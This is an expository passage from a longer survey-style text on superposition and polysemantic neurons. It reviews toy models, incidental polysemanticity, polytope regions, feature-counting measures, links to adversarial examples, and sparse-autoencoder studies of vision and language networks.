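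Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition itself, and the division into monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, would probably appear in real networks, but they were much less certain about the regular shapes. Their main evidence is that the toy models agree with what researchers had already seen. For example, the share of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 increases with depth. The theory can explain this, because later layers detect more specific things, such as floppy ears, which are rarer than edges. But the researchers knew about the trend before they built the model, and they did not measure how often the features of each layer occur. Doing so would require a list of those features, which superposition makes hard to obtain.

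## Can neurons be polysemantic without superposition?

Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, and superposition, in the sense of the toy models, is one proposed cause. Superposition implies polysemantic neurons. For example, if a layer of 528 neurons represents 600 features, at least one neuron must take part in more than one of them. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, in a layer with at least as many neurons as features.

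The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition in terms of feature directions rather than neurons. The directions must overlap, and a single method of reading them must recover each feature to a stated accuracy. To show that a layer holds more features than dimensions, researchers must also count the features that pass this test.

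### Features that fit but do not line up

The two-neuron rotation described earlier is the simplest case of mixed neurons without superposition. The ReLU makes it useful for a network to align its features with its neurons, but the benefit can be small. If misaligned dog and car features cause errors only in photographs that contain both, and such photographs are rare, aligning the features with neurons reduces the training loss very little.

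A computation may also call for mixed neurons. One way to multiply two numbers is to use

xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²] / 4

and approximate each square with a few ReLU neurons. Those neurons respond to both x and y, although the layer has only two variables to represent. Someone who thinks of x + y and x − y as the natural features would call the same neurons monosemantic.

The remedy for polysemanticity depends on its cause. If a layer has enough dimensions for its features but the features aren't aligned with its neurons, a change of axes can give each feature its own axis. No change of axes can do this for 600 features in 528 dimensions. Shi and colleagues point out that principal component analysis and independent component analysis return at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions. Such a method might therefore separate the features mixed together in many polysemantic neurons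 without addressing superposition.

### Mixing by accident

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues showed in *Incidental polysemanticity* (2023) that features can come to share a neuron by chance. A network starts training with random weights, so some neurons already respond slightly to a useful feature, and training amplifies that response. If one neuron happens to have the strongest initial response to both dogs and airplanes, it may end up representing both, even though other neurons are unused.

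Their network resembles the first toy model of superposition, but it has at least as many neurons (m) as features (n). Each input contains exactly one feature, and training penalizes the sum of the absolute hidden activations. Let W(i, k) be the weight that connects feature i to neuron k. Apart from interference between features, the size of each nonzero weight changes at the rate

(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) · |W(i, k)| − λ

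where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of the feature's direction and λ is the strength of the penalty. Large weights grow faster than small ones, but the penalty subtracts the same amount from each. Suppose that ‖Wᵢ‖² is 0.9 and λ is 0.01. A weight of 0.3 then grows at a rate of 0.02, while a weight of 0.05 shrinks at a rate of 0.005. As the small weights disappear, the size that a weight needs in order to survive rises, until a single neuron represents the feature.

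Two features have the same strongest neuron with probability 1/m, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features. In half of these collisions the two weights have the same sign. Each feature then wrongly raises the other's output, and training drives at least one of them off the neuron. In the other half the signs are opposite, so the wrong output is negative and the final ReLU removes it. Nothing pushes these features apart, which leaves about

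n² / (4m)

polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, the formula predicts about 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks across this range, and the results followed the formula fairly closely. Getting rid of accidental mixing by adding neurons would take roughly as many neurons as the square of the number of features.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to image classifiers. As in the first toy model, features that share a neuron have opposite signs, which cannot explain a neuron like 4e:55. Lecomte and colleagues suggest that sharing could also be harmless if two features never occur in the same context and the context shows which one is present. They also penalize activations, which is uncommon in practice, although *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, another version of the work, reports that noise in the neurons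 can have the same effect. Each input in their data has only one feature, so sharing a neuron never does any harm. They consider this assumption fairly realistic, since most unrelated features rarely occur together, but agree that it needs testing.

Other toy experiments also suggest that some mixing is avoidable. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) made networks more monosemantic without increasing the loss, just by changing which of several solutions training reached.

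This weakens the inference that training favored mixing cars with dogs in InceptionV1's car circuit. The dog neurons that receive the car signal may have responded a little to cars from the start, and training would have put little pressure on the network to remove that response if cars and dogs seldom appeared together.

### One property that people do not name

Some neurons may only look polysemantic. The turtle-and-diver neuron might have responded to a goggle-like outline, and Mu and Andreas found a neuron that detected vertical rails but was labeled with a list of unrelated objects.

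*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies a similar problem in measures of superposition for language models. Inputs that researchers assign to different concepts may contain the same word in different senses. A neuron that responds to the word "bank", for example, would seem to represent both rivers and finance, although it detects only one string of letters. Whether two triggers count as unrelated therefore depends partly on how the observer categorizes them.

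This explanation is hard to refute unless someone names the property, since one can always suppose that something unknown unites cats and cars.

### Regions instead of directions

Linear directions may also be the wrong unit of analysis. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Sid Black and colleagues point out that the size of an activation can change its meaning. For example, if an activation has size a, a later neuron that computes max(0, a − 5) is off when a is 4 and on when a is 8, even though the direction is the same. When they scaled up a hidden layer's activations for a photograph of a cougar, InceptionV1 classified it as a cheetah.

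Their alternative unit comes from the geometry of the ReLU. Each neuron divides its input space with a flat boundary and is on at one side and off at the other. The boundaries of many neurons cut the space into regions called polytopes. Within one polytope the same neurons are on, so the network computes only weighted sums plus constants. Crossing a boundary switches one neuron, so the network usually processes inputs in neighbouring polytopes similarly. Black and colleagues propose that a feature is a group of neighbouring polytopes. A polysemantic neuron would then be an axis that points partly towards several such groups, each with one meaning.

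They tested three predictions on InceptionV1:

- Small regions should have one meaning. The researchers clustered activations from single image positions, and most clusters did, such as a particular kind of animal. This is weak evidence for polytopes, because any method that groups sufficiently similar activations should give similar images, as the researchers acknowledge.
- Boundaries should be denser between different classes. The researchers counted how many later neurons switched on or off between two images and divided by the distance between the images' activations. The result was higher for images of different classes than for images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically clear, grew in later layers and did not appear in an untrained network.
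- As someone scales an activation, the predicted class should change where boundaries are dense. This was only partly true. There was a dense shell of boundaries between the original activation and zero, but the class also changed at large activations, where boundaries were sparse.

The same study also gives a reason to keep analyzing networks in terms of directions. Non-negative matrix factorization found largely monosemantic directions in InceptionV1, even though individual neurons were polysemantic, including one that responded to both dog noses and metal poles. Black and colleagues were unsure whether polytopes would be practical, since their number grows exponentially with the number of neurons and nobody knew how to break them down into features that people could study separately. Their results support the view that a direction keeps its meaning only over a limited range of activations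 more than they support abandoning directions.

Zhou and colleagues also used a network with batch normalization, which the original InceptionV1 lacked. They suspected that batch normalization weakens the alignment between features and neurons, so some of the mixing may be specific to this version.

### Superposition with no neuron to interpret

Superposition can also exist in a layer whose neurons nobody is interpreting, such as the hidden layer of the first toy model. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a real classifier. ResNet-18 calculates scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes from the activations of 512 neurons. The weights for each class form a direction, and at most 512 directions can be at right angles to one another. Some class directions must therefore overlap, whatever the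 neurons respond to.

This counts as superposition only if each class is a feature of the layer. If every neuron detected a single part or texture, such as fur or wheels, the directions for two dog breeds would still overlap because both use the fur neuron, but the layer would have no more features than neurons. The classifier also only needs to give the right class the highest score, which is easier than recovering the value of every feature. The number of classes alone therefore cannot explain why a neuron responds to both cats and cars.

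### Counting features in a trained network

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, proposed a measure for networks whose features are unknown. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer, add up how strongly each of its learned directions is active over many inputs, and convert these totals into shares pᵢ that add up to 1. The number of "effective features" is

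F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

and the degree of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. Four directions with equal shares count as four effective features. If one of them has 70 percent of the activation and the others 10 percent each, they count as about 2.6. In a layer of two neurons, the measure would be 2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. Anything above 1 counts as superposition.

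In 100 toy models with known features, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with values calculated directly from the weights. For real networks, it assumes that features are directions, that they contribute independently, and that the autoencoder finds the right ones. When the sparsity penalty was too weak, the count kept rising as the autoencoder grew, because the autoencoder split single features into several. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using their measure to compare networks analysed in the same way, and not as a literal count. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) adds that an autoencoder's learned features can themselves be polysemantic when the underlying features often occur together.

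The measure also gives little weight to rare features. A layer could have 1,000 interpretable features but only 50 effective ones if most were rarely active. The toy models predict superposition mainly for rare features, so a value below 1 does not rule it out.

One experiment by Bereska and colleagues suggests that polysemanticity can increase while superposition decreases. Earlier work had found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic, because each feature needs backup copies in case training switches a neuron off. In small networks trained on an artificial task, Bereska and colleagues found that dropout cut the number of effective features by up to half. They suggest that the copies leave room for fewer features.

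### The link to adversarial examples

Much of the evidence about superposition in trained networks comes from research on adversarial examples, which the toy models had already linked to overlapping features. Stevinson and colleagues tested this link on small networks in which they controlled the number of dimensions. To turn class a into class b, the best small change alters the evidence for any class c in proportion to

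w_c · (w_b − w_a)

where each w is the direction of a class. If the directions are at right angles, changing the evidence for a third class does not help. If they overlap, it does. The attacks that a standard algorithm found closely matched this prediction, with a cosine of 0.92 to 0.97. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, its directions became orthogonal and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. In vision transformers with a deliberately narrow final layer, the match between attacks and interference was stronger when the layer was narrower. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

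Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, consider superposition a possible primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions on a mixture of normal and adversarial inputs, which made the networks more robust and reduced the number of features per dimension. They then applied sparse autoencoders to versions of ResNet-18 trained to resist attacks of different strengths. The more robust the network, the more accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct its activations with a fixed number of active directions. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. But the activations might also be easier to reconstruct because they vary in simpler ways, without any change in how features overlap.

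Bereska and colleagues found that the effect of adversarial training varied with the task, the layer and the network's width. Adversarially trained networks had up to twice as many effective features on two-class problems, but up to 60 percent fewer on ten-class problems. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features while the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. The reduction that Gorton and Lewis reported might reflect the fact that ImageNet is a much harder task than CIFAR-10, but the two studies also used different measures. Robustness is therefore a poor substitute for counting features, and neither study tested whether individual neurons were polysemantic because of superposition.

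### Telling the causes apart

Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained network. The causes do, however, lead to different expectations:

| Cause | In a wider layer | In a separately trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Mixing stops once there is room for every useful feature | Rare or less important features share neurons again, perhaps in new combinations |
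| Accident | Mixing falls gradually and continues even with spare neurons | Combinations change, and can include common, important features |
| Misalignment | Mixing need not fall | Neurons may mix differently, but a change of axes separates the features |
| Unnamed property | The apparent mixture can remain | The same apparent mixture is likely to return |

These expectations come from simple models, and several causes may operate in the same layer. The experiment that widened AlexNet cannot distinguish these causes, because it counted the concepts in a layer rather than the meanings of each neuron.

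The most direct evidence for superposition would be a list of more features than the layer has dimensions, each recoverable and used by later layers. A search that uses only linear classifiers could undercount these features. When two independent, equally common features share one dimension in opposite directions, a linear readout explains at most half of the variation in each, however rare they are. A ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly if they are rare enough.

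Overlapping directions are not enough to show superposition either, because accidental mixing also produces them. Unused dimensions in the same layer would suggest that the mixing was accidental. So would evidence that, early in training, the neuron responded slightly more than its neighbours to both features before it had learned either. Lecomte and colleagues also suggest copying a polysemantic neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise and continuing to train, hoping that each copy would take over one feature. This might separate the features without revealing why they were mixed, since the copy also gives a crowded layer an extra dimension.

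Researchers could test whether a neuron like 4e:55 responds to a property that cats and cars share, such as a particular curve. They could generate images that have the curve but no cat or car, and images of cats and cars without the curve. If the neuron responds only to the images with the curve, it has one meaning. To test the polytope account, they could scale the layer's activations within their normal range and check whether the same direction starts to affect later layers differently.

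## What have sparse decompositions found in vision networks?

When the neurons of a layer mix features, researchers try to describe the layer with other directions. Vision researchers did this before the theory of superposition existed, by grouping neurons or by mapping whole patterns of activation. Since 2024 many have used sparse autoencoders, which can learn more directions than a layer has neurons. People usually understand learned directions better than neurons, but that alone does not show that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, because the same is true of methods that learn only a few directions.

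### Groups of neurons and maps of activations

For one photograph, a layer of InceptionV1 produces a table A with a row for each image position and a column for each neuron. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* simplified such tables with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which finds two smaller tables whose product is close to the original:

A ≈ Z · D

Each row of D is a weighted group of neurons, and Z gives the activity of each group at each position. Neither table can contain negative numbers, so the groups cannot cancel each other out. The researchers found that this restriction made the groups less efficient at reproducing the activations, but the groups seemed more independent and meaningful.

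The groups were meant to reduce tens of thousands of activations to something a person can take in, so there were only a few, and they applied to a single photograph. Each photograph needed its own factorization. The groups therefore did not form a list of what the layer can represent.

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) gave an overview of a whole layer. The researchers looked beyond individual neurons because they argued that neurons rarely act alone, just as studying the 26 letters teaches less about English than studying the words they form. They ran a million images through InceptionV1 and recorded all of a layer's activations at one random position in each image. An algorithm placed similar patterns of activation close together on a flat map. The researchers then divided the map into cells, averaged the patterns in each cell and generated an image for each average.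 Across the map of layer mixed4c, the images change from animal heads to fur, then to legs, bare ground, beaches and open water.

An atlas shows which patterns occur but does not separate them into components. If a position contains both fur and grass, its pattern and the picture for that cell include both. NMF does separate patterns, but into far fewer groups than the layer has neurons. Neither method could therefore list more features than neurons.

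### Splitting one neuron at a time

Another approach is to start from a neuron that seems polysemantic and look for its separate meanings. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, did this in a late layer of Inception V3, a successor of InceptionV1:

1. Find the 100 images that activate the neuron most. For each one, record the activations of all 2,048 neurons in the layer, averaged over the image.
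2. Merge images with similar activations into groups until the remaining groups are further apart than a chosen threshold. This determines the number of groups.
3. Regroup the images with k-means clustering, remove outliers and drop any group with fewer than five images.
4. Average the activations in each group. The result is a direction, which the researchers call a concept vector.

Neuron 35 responded to apples and to sports scenes, and the method found a direction for each. Three of the neuron's top images showed a net-like pattern, but the method discarded this group because it was too small, so it may have missed a third meaning. Neuron 1 responded to underwater scenes. At one threshold, the method found separate directions for scuba divers and for scenes such as coral, but at a higher threshold it found only one direction. The number of meanings found therefore depends partly on the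 researcher's settings.

Eight people tested the directions found for the first eight neurons. They always spotted the one image that belonged to a different direction, and they agreed with the proposed labels 97 percent of the time. But the questions covered only the new directions, so these results can't be compared with scores for the neurons themselves.

A year later, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, in *PURE*, split neurons by their inputs instead. For each of a neuron's 100 strongest images, they calculated how much each neuron i in the layer below contributed to the activation of neuron k:

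r(i) = a(i) · ∂a(k)/∂a(i)

The contribution of neuron i to neuron k is the activation of neuron i multiplied by the rate at which neuron k changes with it. If neuron k detects hairy dogs through one set of inputs and mazes through another, the lists of contributions for different images should form two clusters. The method treats each cluster as a "virtual neuron" and assigns a new image to the nearest one. In several versions of ResNet, it separated unrelated meanings such as lipstick and boars.

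Clustering by contributions can avoid separating images by objects that the neuron doesn't use. For example, one neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon. Clustering by activations, as O'Mahony and colleagues did, could separate two of its images because one contained an airplane and the other a boat, even though the neuron used neither. When Dreyer and colleagues measured image similarity with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, clustering by contributions gave better separated groups than clustering by activations. They did not test the groups on people.

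A neuron can have one meaning even if it receives different inputs. The dog-head neuron in InceptionV1 receives left-facing and right-facing heads through separate pathways, so this method might wrongly split it in two. The main experiments also divided every neuron into exactly two clusters, whether or not it was polysemantic. Both methods use only the 100 images that activate a neuron most strongly, so they can miss meanings that activate it more weakly. They can also miss a feature that many neurons represent weakly and none represents strongly.

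### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions in a whole layer at once. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to explain, which itself stays unchanged. If x is the list of activations at one image position, the autoencoder works as follows:

1. The encoder computes a weighted sum of the activations for each of m learned directions, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero. This gives activations f₁, …, f_m.
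2. The decoder multiplies each direction dᵢ by its activation and adds them up: x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ⋯, where b is a constant.
3. Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and the constants to minimize

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + ⋯ + f_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, whose strength λ the researcher chooses. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with as many directions as neurons could copy the neurons and have no error.

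The earlier example with two neurons shows what the penalty does. A beagle activates neuron A, a labrador activates neuron B and a car activates both, so a photograph of a car gives activations of (10, 10). The autoencoder can represent this as 10 units of beagle plus 10 units of labrador, with a penalty of 20λ. If it has a third direction halfway between the two axes, it can represent the same point as 14.1 units of car, with a penalty of 14.1λ. Both descriptions are exact, but the second has the smaller penalty, so training favours a separate direction for cars. With only two directions, the autoencoder would have to leave out one of the three features. Under superposition theory, it therefore needs more directions than there are neurons.

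The autoencoder cannot recover information that the layer has lost. Like the next layer in the earlier example, it would mistake a beagle beside a labrador for a car.

The penalty also pulls every activation slightly below the value that would reproduce x best. Some newer designs therefore drop the penalty and keep only the K largest activations, a rule called TopK. BatchTopK applies a similar limit across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more directions than others. A Matryoshka autoencoder must also reconstruct the input from just the first part of its list of directions, then from a longer part, and so on.

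### The missing curve detectors

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network in which researchers had first described many polysemantic neurons. The study covered five early layers and used two to eight times as many directions as neurons. It focused on curve detectors, which were probably the best understood neurons in the network.

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) had reported that these neurons "collectively span all orientations". Gorton tested this with artificial curves of many angles and sizes. Some learned directions closely matched the known neurons, while others responded to angles for which there was no neuron.

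This result is compatible with superposition but does not require it. Angle is continuous. If a curve's angle lies between the preferred angles of two neurons and the curve weakly excites both, the two activations together already encode its angle. An autoencoder with spare directions can give that combination its own direction, and more directions could divide the range of angles more finely.

The study also broke up neurons that seemed to mix things:

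- Neuron 44 of layer conv2d1, which earlier researchers had been unable to categorize, split into detectors for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and more complex patterns.
- Neuron 376 of mixed3b, which detects boundaries with a preference for fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.
- Neuron 359 of mixed3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, split into one direction for each curve and a third that still responded to both.

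Gorton suspected that the third direction for neuron 359 was a fault of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. The response of the double-curve direction shrank, while those of the two single-curve directions grew. This supports the suspicion but also means that how cleanly a neuron splits depends on the strength of the penalty, λ.

Gorton calls the paper a very early report and presents examples instead of a systematic count. InceptionV1 divides each of its later layers into parallel branches with windows of different sizes, and Gorton first trained autoencoders for mixed3b on only the branch with 5-by-5 windows. This simplification turned out to be wrong. When Gorton trained an autoencoder on the whole layer, many directions drew on several branches, and even the direction most specialized to the 5-by-5 branch had only about 80 percent of its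 positive weight there. Bozoukov later reported examples of features spread across layers as well. An autoencoder trained on one layer or branch may therefore capture only part of a feature.

### Neurons and learned directions compared

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared neurons with learned directions in three experiments with 481 participants. They took 80 neurons each from ResNet-50 and VGG16. For each neuron, they collected the 300 images that activated it most strongly and used NMF to find ten directions in its layer. They then tested the direction that was most often the strongest across those images. Participants took a version of the earlier prediction tests, choosing between two new images.

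Participants found the directions consistently easier to interpret than the neurons, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. The researchers tested only one of the ten directions for each neuron, so the other nine may be less clear. A layer has far more than ten neurons, so the improvement did not depend on having more directions than dimensions.

Colin and colleagues also measured how closely the directions lined up with neurons. For a direction d in a layer of p neurons, the measure is

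H = (√p − ‖d‖₁ / ‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values and ‖d‖₂ is the length of d. The result is 1 for a single neuron and 0 for an equal mixture of the whole layer. With 256 neurons, an equal mixture of nine scores 0.87. The directions in ResNet-50 were less aligned with neurons than those in VGG16, and the researchers concluded that ResNet-50 has more superposition. However, H measures only alignment, and misaligned features need not be in superposition.

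*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison for sparse autoencoders. Its monosemanticity score for a unit, meaning a neuron or a learned direction, is the average similarity between pairs of images, as measured by a second network. Each pair is weighted by the product of the unit's activations on the two images. To validate the score, the researchers showed people the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two units and asked which set looked more focused. People chose the higher-scoring unit 79 percent of the time, and 94 percent when the two scores were very different.

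They applied the score to several layers of CLIP. The best original neuron in each layer scored 0.01. The best direction from a Matryoshka autoencoder scored at least 0.82 when the autoencoder had no more directions than the layer had neurons, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. In the last layer, about 90 percent of the directions from the same-width autoencoder scored higher than the neurons.

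The gap probably exaggerates the difference between neurons and learned directions. Before calculating the weights, Pach and colleagues rescale each unit's activations to run from 0 to 1. The neurons they studied can have negative activations, so an ordinary image may end up near 0.5. A pair of ordinary images gets a weight of about a quarter, and such pairs vastly outnumber pairs of strongly activating images. The neuron's score therefore stays close to the average similarity of random images, even if the images that activate it most all show parrots. A learned direction avoids this problem because its activation is exactly zero on most images. The comparison still shows, like the NMF experiments, that much of the gain comes without adding directions.

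### Explaining a direction by adding it to a blank image

A direction still needs a description, and its strongest images can mislead in the same way as those of a neuron. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, used models that combine an image network with a language model. They gave the image network a plain white picture and added one learned direction to its activations at every position:

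h ← h + α · d

Here h is the list of activations at a position, and α sets the strength. They then prompted the language model to describe the visual input. This method needs no collection of photographs, and it tests what a direction causes rather than what it occurs with.

Steering alone usually gave worse explanations than showing the language model the five images that activated the direction most strongly. In one test, an image generator drew pictures from each explanation, and the researchers calculated how often such a picture activated the direction more than a random photograph did. For Gemma 3, one of the two models, the rate was 68 percent with steering and 79 percent with top images with the active regions highlighted. Combining the two methods raised it to 84 percent.

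Steering was better at avoiding an old error, now seen in learned directions, of naming an animal when the direction represents the background. For one direction, the explanation from top images was a bird perched on a branch, while steering gave a dense cluster of thin branches with berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 directions for which the two methods differed most. In 125 of them, the language model named an animal when given top images with the active regions highlighted, while steering described a background. When the researchers hid the inactive regions instead of highlighting the active ones, the number fell to 23 for Gemma 3.

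A good set of directions can still be easier to interpret in some networks than in others. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers and tested the resulting directions on 377 people. After seeing example images, participants clicked where they thought a direction would respond in a new photograph. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median score was 86 for a network trained on labelled photographs, 80 for CLIP, and 71 for DINOv2, which learns without labels. More capable networks were not easier to interpret. Directions that responded in small, well-defined regions tended to be easier to interpret.

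Participants who wrote descriptions were most confident about DINOv2, even though it had the lowest score for locating responses. Their confidence is therefore poor evidence that a direction is clear.

The 2026 study also found a flaw in the usual test with two new images. The researchers replaced the strongly activating reference images with images that activated the unit moderately, which should reveal almost nothing. Participants still chose correctly 60 percent of the time for ResNet-50 and 54 percent for a vision transformer, probably by ruling out the image that resembled the weakly activating examples. Scores from this test, including those for neurons in earlier studies, therefore overstate how well people understand a unit, by an amount that varies between networks.

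### Faults and replies

One objection is that autoencoders leave part of the activations unexplained. In the last layer of CLIP, an autoencoder that used 20 directions at a time explained 67 percent of the variation, and one that used 50 explained 75 percent. Allowing more directions explains more of the variation, but the description can stop being usefully sparse. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), by Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 250 active directions explained 82 percent of the variation in an early layer of a smaller CLIP model. Explaining 98 percent took 1,479 active directions, more than the layer's 768 dimensions.

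The unexplained part also affects the network's performance. Replacing the layer's activations with the reconstruction from 250 directions raised the model's loss from 3.4 to 4.5. The reconstruction counts as recovering 91 percent of the layer's effect, but only because deleting the layer's output raises the loss to 16.3.

Autoencoders can also merge or split features. Suppose one direction represents dogs in general and another, at a right angle to it, represents what distinguishes beagles from other dogs. If a beagle activates both by 10 units, the sparsity penalty is 20λ. A single direction for the whole beagle reduces the penalty to 14.1λ, and the same kind of reduction gave the car its own direction. The penalty does not distinguish a real feature from a frequent combination of two others. The autoencoder may then switch off its dog direction for beagles, which researchers call feature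 absorption.

The learned directions can change from one training run to the next. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) cites a paper titled *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) presents a method designed for stability and applies it to DINOv2, where it found directions for the shadows of dogs and for barbers but not their customers. Colin and colleagues used NMF in their 2024 study partly because it is more stable. But a stable method can still give the same wrong answer each time.

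Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether sparse autoencoders recover the correct features. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active at once. When all features were equally common, three of four autoencoder designs recovered almost none of them, even though they explained about 67 percent of the variation. The fourth, a TopK autoencoder, recovered 99.9 percent, so the task was possible. When some features were much rarer than others, as is likely in real data, TopK recovered 43 percent and the other designs 7 to 9 percent, mainly the most common features. This is a problem for studying superposition, because the theory predicts that rare features are the most likely to share dimensions.

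In a language model, baseline autoencoders whose directions had to stay close to random starting values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. A high score therefore does not prove that training found meaningful directions. Studies of vision networks that compare learned directions only with neurons do not rule out the possibility that nearly random directions would score about as well.

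Measures of interpretability can disagree. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained 27 autoencoders, one for each combination of three designs, three vision transformers and three sets of images. All of them explained at least 89 percent of the variation. The researchers then had a language model predict each direction's activations from captions of small image patches. The average correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, and it was not strongly related to the monosemanticity score or to reconstruction quality.

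Some of this disagreement may come from the tests. The captions lose visual detail, and the check against human judgement used two directions and 14 images. In the simplest design, about half of all directions were active at once, so those autoencoders were hardly sparse. The monosemanticity score also depends on how researchers calculate it. The published formula divides by the number of image pairs instead of their total weight, so a direction active on 1 percent of images could never score above 0.0001. Pach and colleagues report scores near 1, which must come from a different calculation. Chiaburu and colleagues found scores between 0.0004 and 0.11, which may partly reflect this difference.

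### Better directions or more features than dimensions?

The evidence that some directions are easier to understand than neurons is strong because it comes from several methods. Ten NMF directions did better than neurons in human tests, and same-width autoencoders scored higher than neurons on monosemanticity. Klindt and colleagues had earlier found the same with simple clusters. Misalignment between features and neurons could produce all of these results without superposition.

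Sparsity may itself make a description more readable. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), a later paper by Klindt and others, describes a 2012 study of word vectors. A sparse version of the vectors predicted human behaviour and brain activity about as well as a standard compressed version, but people's precision on an interpretability test was 92 percent with the sparse version and 46 percent with the standard one.

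The best evidence for superposition is that larger autoencoders keep finding more interpretable directions. When Pach and colleagues used very wide autoencoders, a smaller share of directions scored highly, but the number that did still rose. Ferrando and colleagues found adequate explanations for about 5,000 of the 7,690 directions in use in Gemma 3's image network, several times the number of dimensions in the layer. We would expect this if the layer represented more features than it has dimensions. But the researcher chooses how many directions to learn, and an autoencoder can split a continuous quantity, such as the angle of a curve, across many of them. Explaining each direction also does not show that the layer represents them all as separate features.

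Steering provides some evidence that later parts of a model use these directions. When Pach and colleagues strengthened a "pencil" direction in CLIP, a language model connected to it wrote about pencils instead of the love poem they had requested. Ferrando and colleagues found that random directions gave much worse explanations than learned ones. These experiments show that a direction can affect the output when researchers add it artificially, often to a blank image, but not that the network relies on it in ordinary photographs or can recover thousands of such features separately.

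Gorton also trained a preliminary autoencoder on mixed4e, the layer that contains the cat-and-car neuron 4e:55, but reported only how its directions were distributed over the branches. Finding one direction for cats and another for cars would show that the neuron mixes two features that the layer as a whole represents separately. It would not establish superposition, because a layer with hundreds of dimensions can represent two features without superposition.

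## Is neuron-level explanation worse in language models?

It is hard to tell whether neurons are less readable in language models than in image classifiers, because researchers have mostly measured the two in different ways. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. This mixture does seem even stranger than a vision neuron that responds to cats and cars, and many researchers have since given up on explaining language models neuron by neuron.

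### Where a transformer keeps its neurons

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token comes next. For each token it keeps a residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to. Attention layers move information between tokens. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which contain about two thirds of the weights, process each token separately.

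The neurons are in the MLP layers. If h is the stream as it enters the layer, neuron i has the activation

aᵢ = f(kᵢ · h)

and the layer adds a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + ⋯ to the stream. Here kᵢ lists the neuron's input weights, vᵢ lists its output weights, and f is a ReLU or a smoother relative of it.

The neurons form a privileged basis because the activation function f acts on each one separately. No such function acts on the residual stream. Apart from some details of how layers rescale their input, one could rotate the stream's axes and adjust the weights to match without changing the predictions. The stream therefore has no obvious neurons to explain, although de Varda and colleagues found its axes slightly better than random ones.

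In AlexNet, everything that one layer passes to the next goes through neurons. In a transformer, both MLP and attention layers add to the residual stream, and a complete list of labelled neurons would describe only what the MLP layers add. Vision transformers have the same gap, so it comes from the architecture rather than the use of text.

### Patterns in the strongest examples

Language networks had readable neurons before transformers existed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how researchers in the mid-2010s inspected recurrent networks by hand and found neurons that tracked quotes, brackets and the length of a line.

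In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) counted the patterns per neuron more systematically. They sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer transformer and found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each neuron most. For each neuron, one graduate student looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. The student found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers the texts often shared only their last word, such as "substitutes", while in the upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

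Two patterns can describe the same examples, so an average of 3.6 patterns does not mean 3.6 unrelated meanings. For instance, one neuron's texts were about the military and also ended in "base" or "bases". The threshold for a pattern was also low, at three matching texts out of 25, and the study did not have the students look for patterns in randomly chosen texts for comparison.

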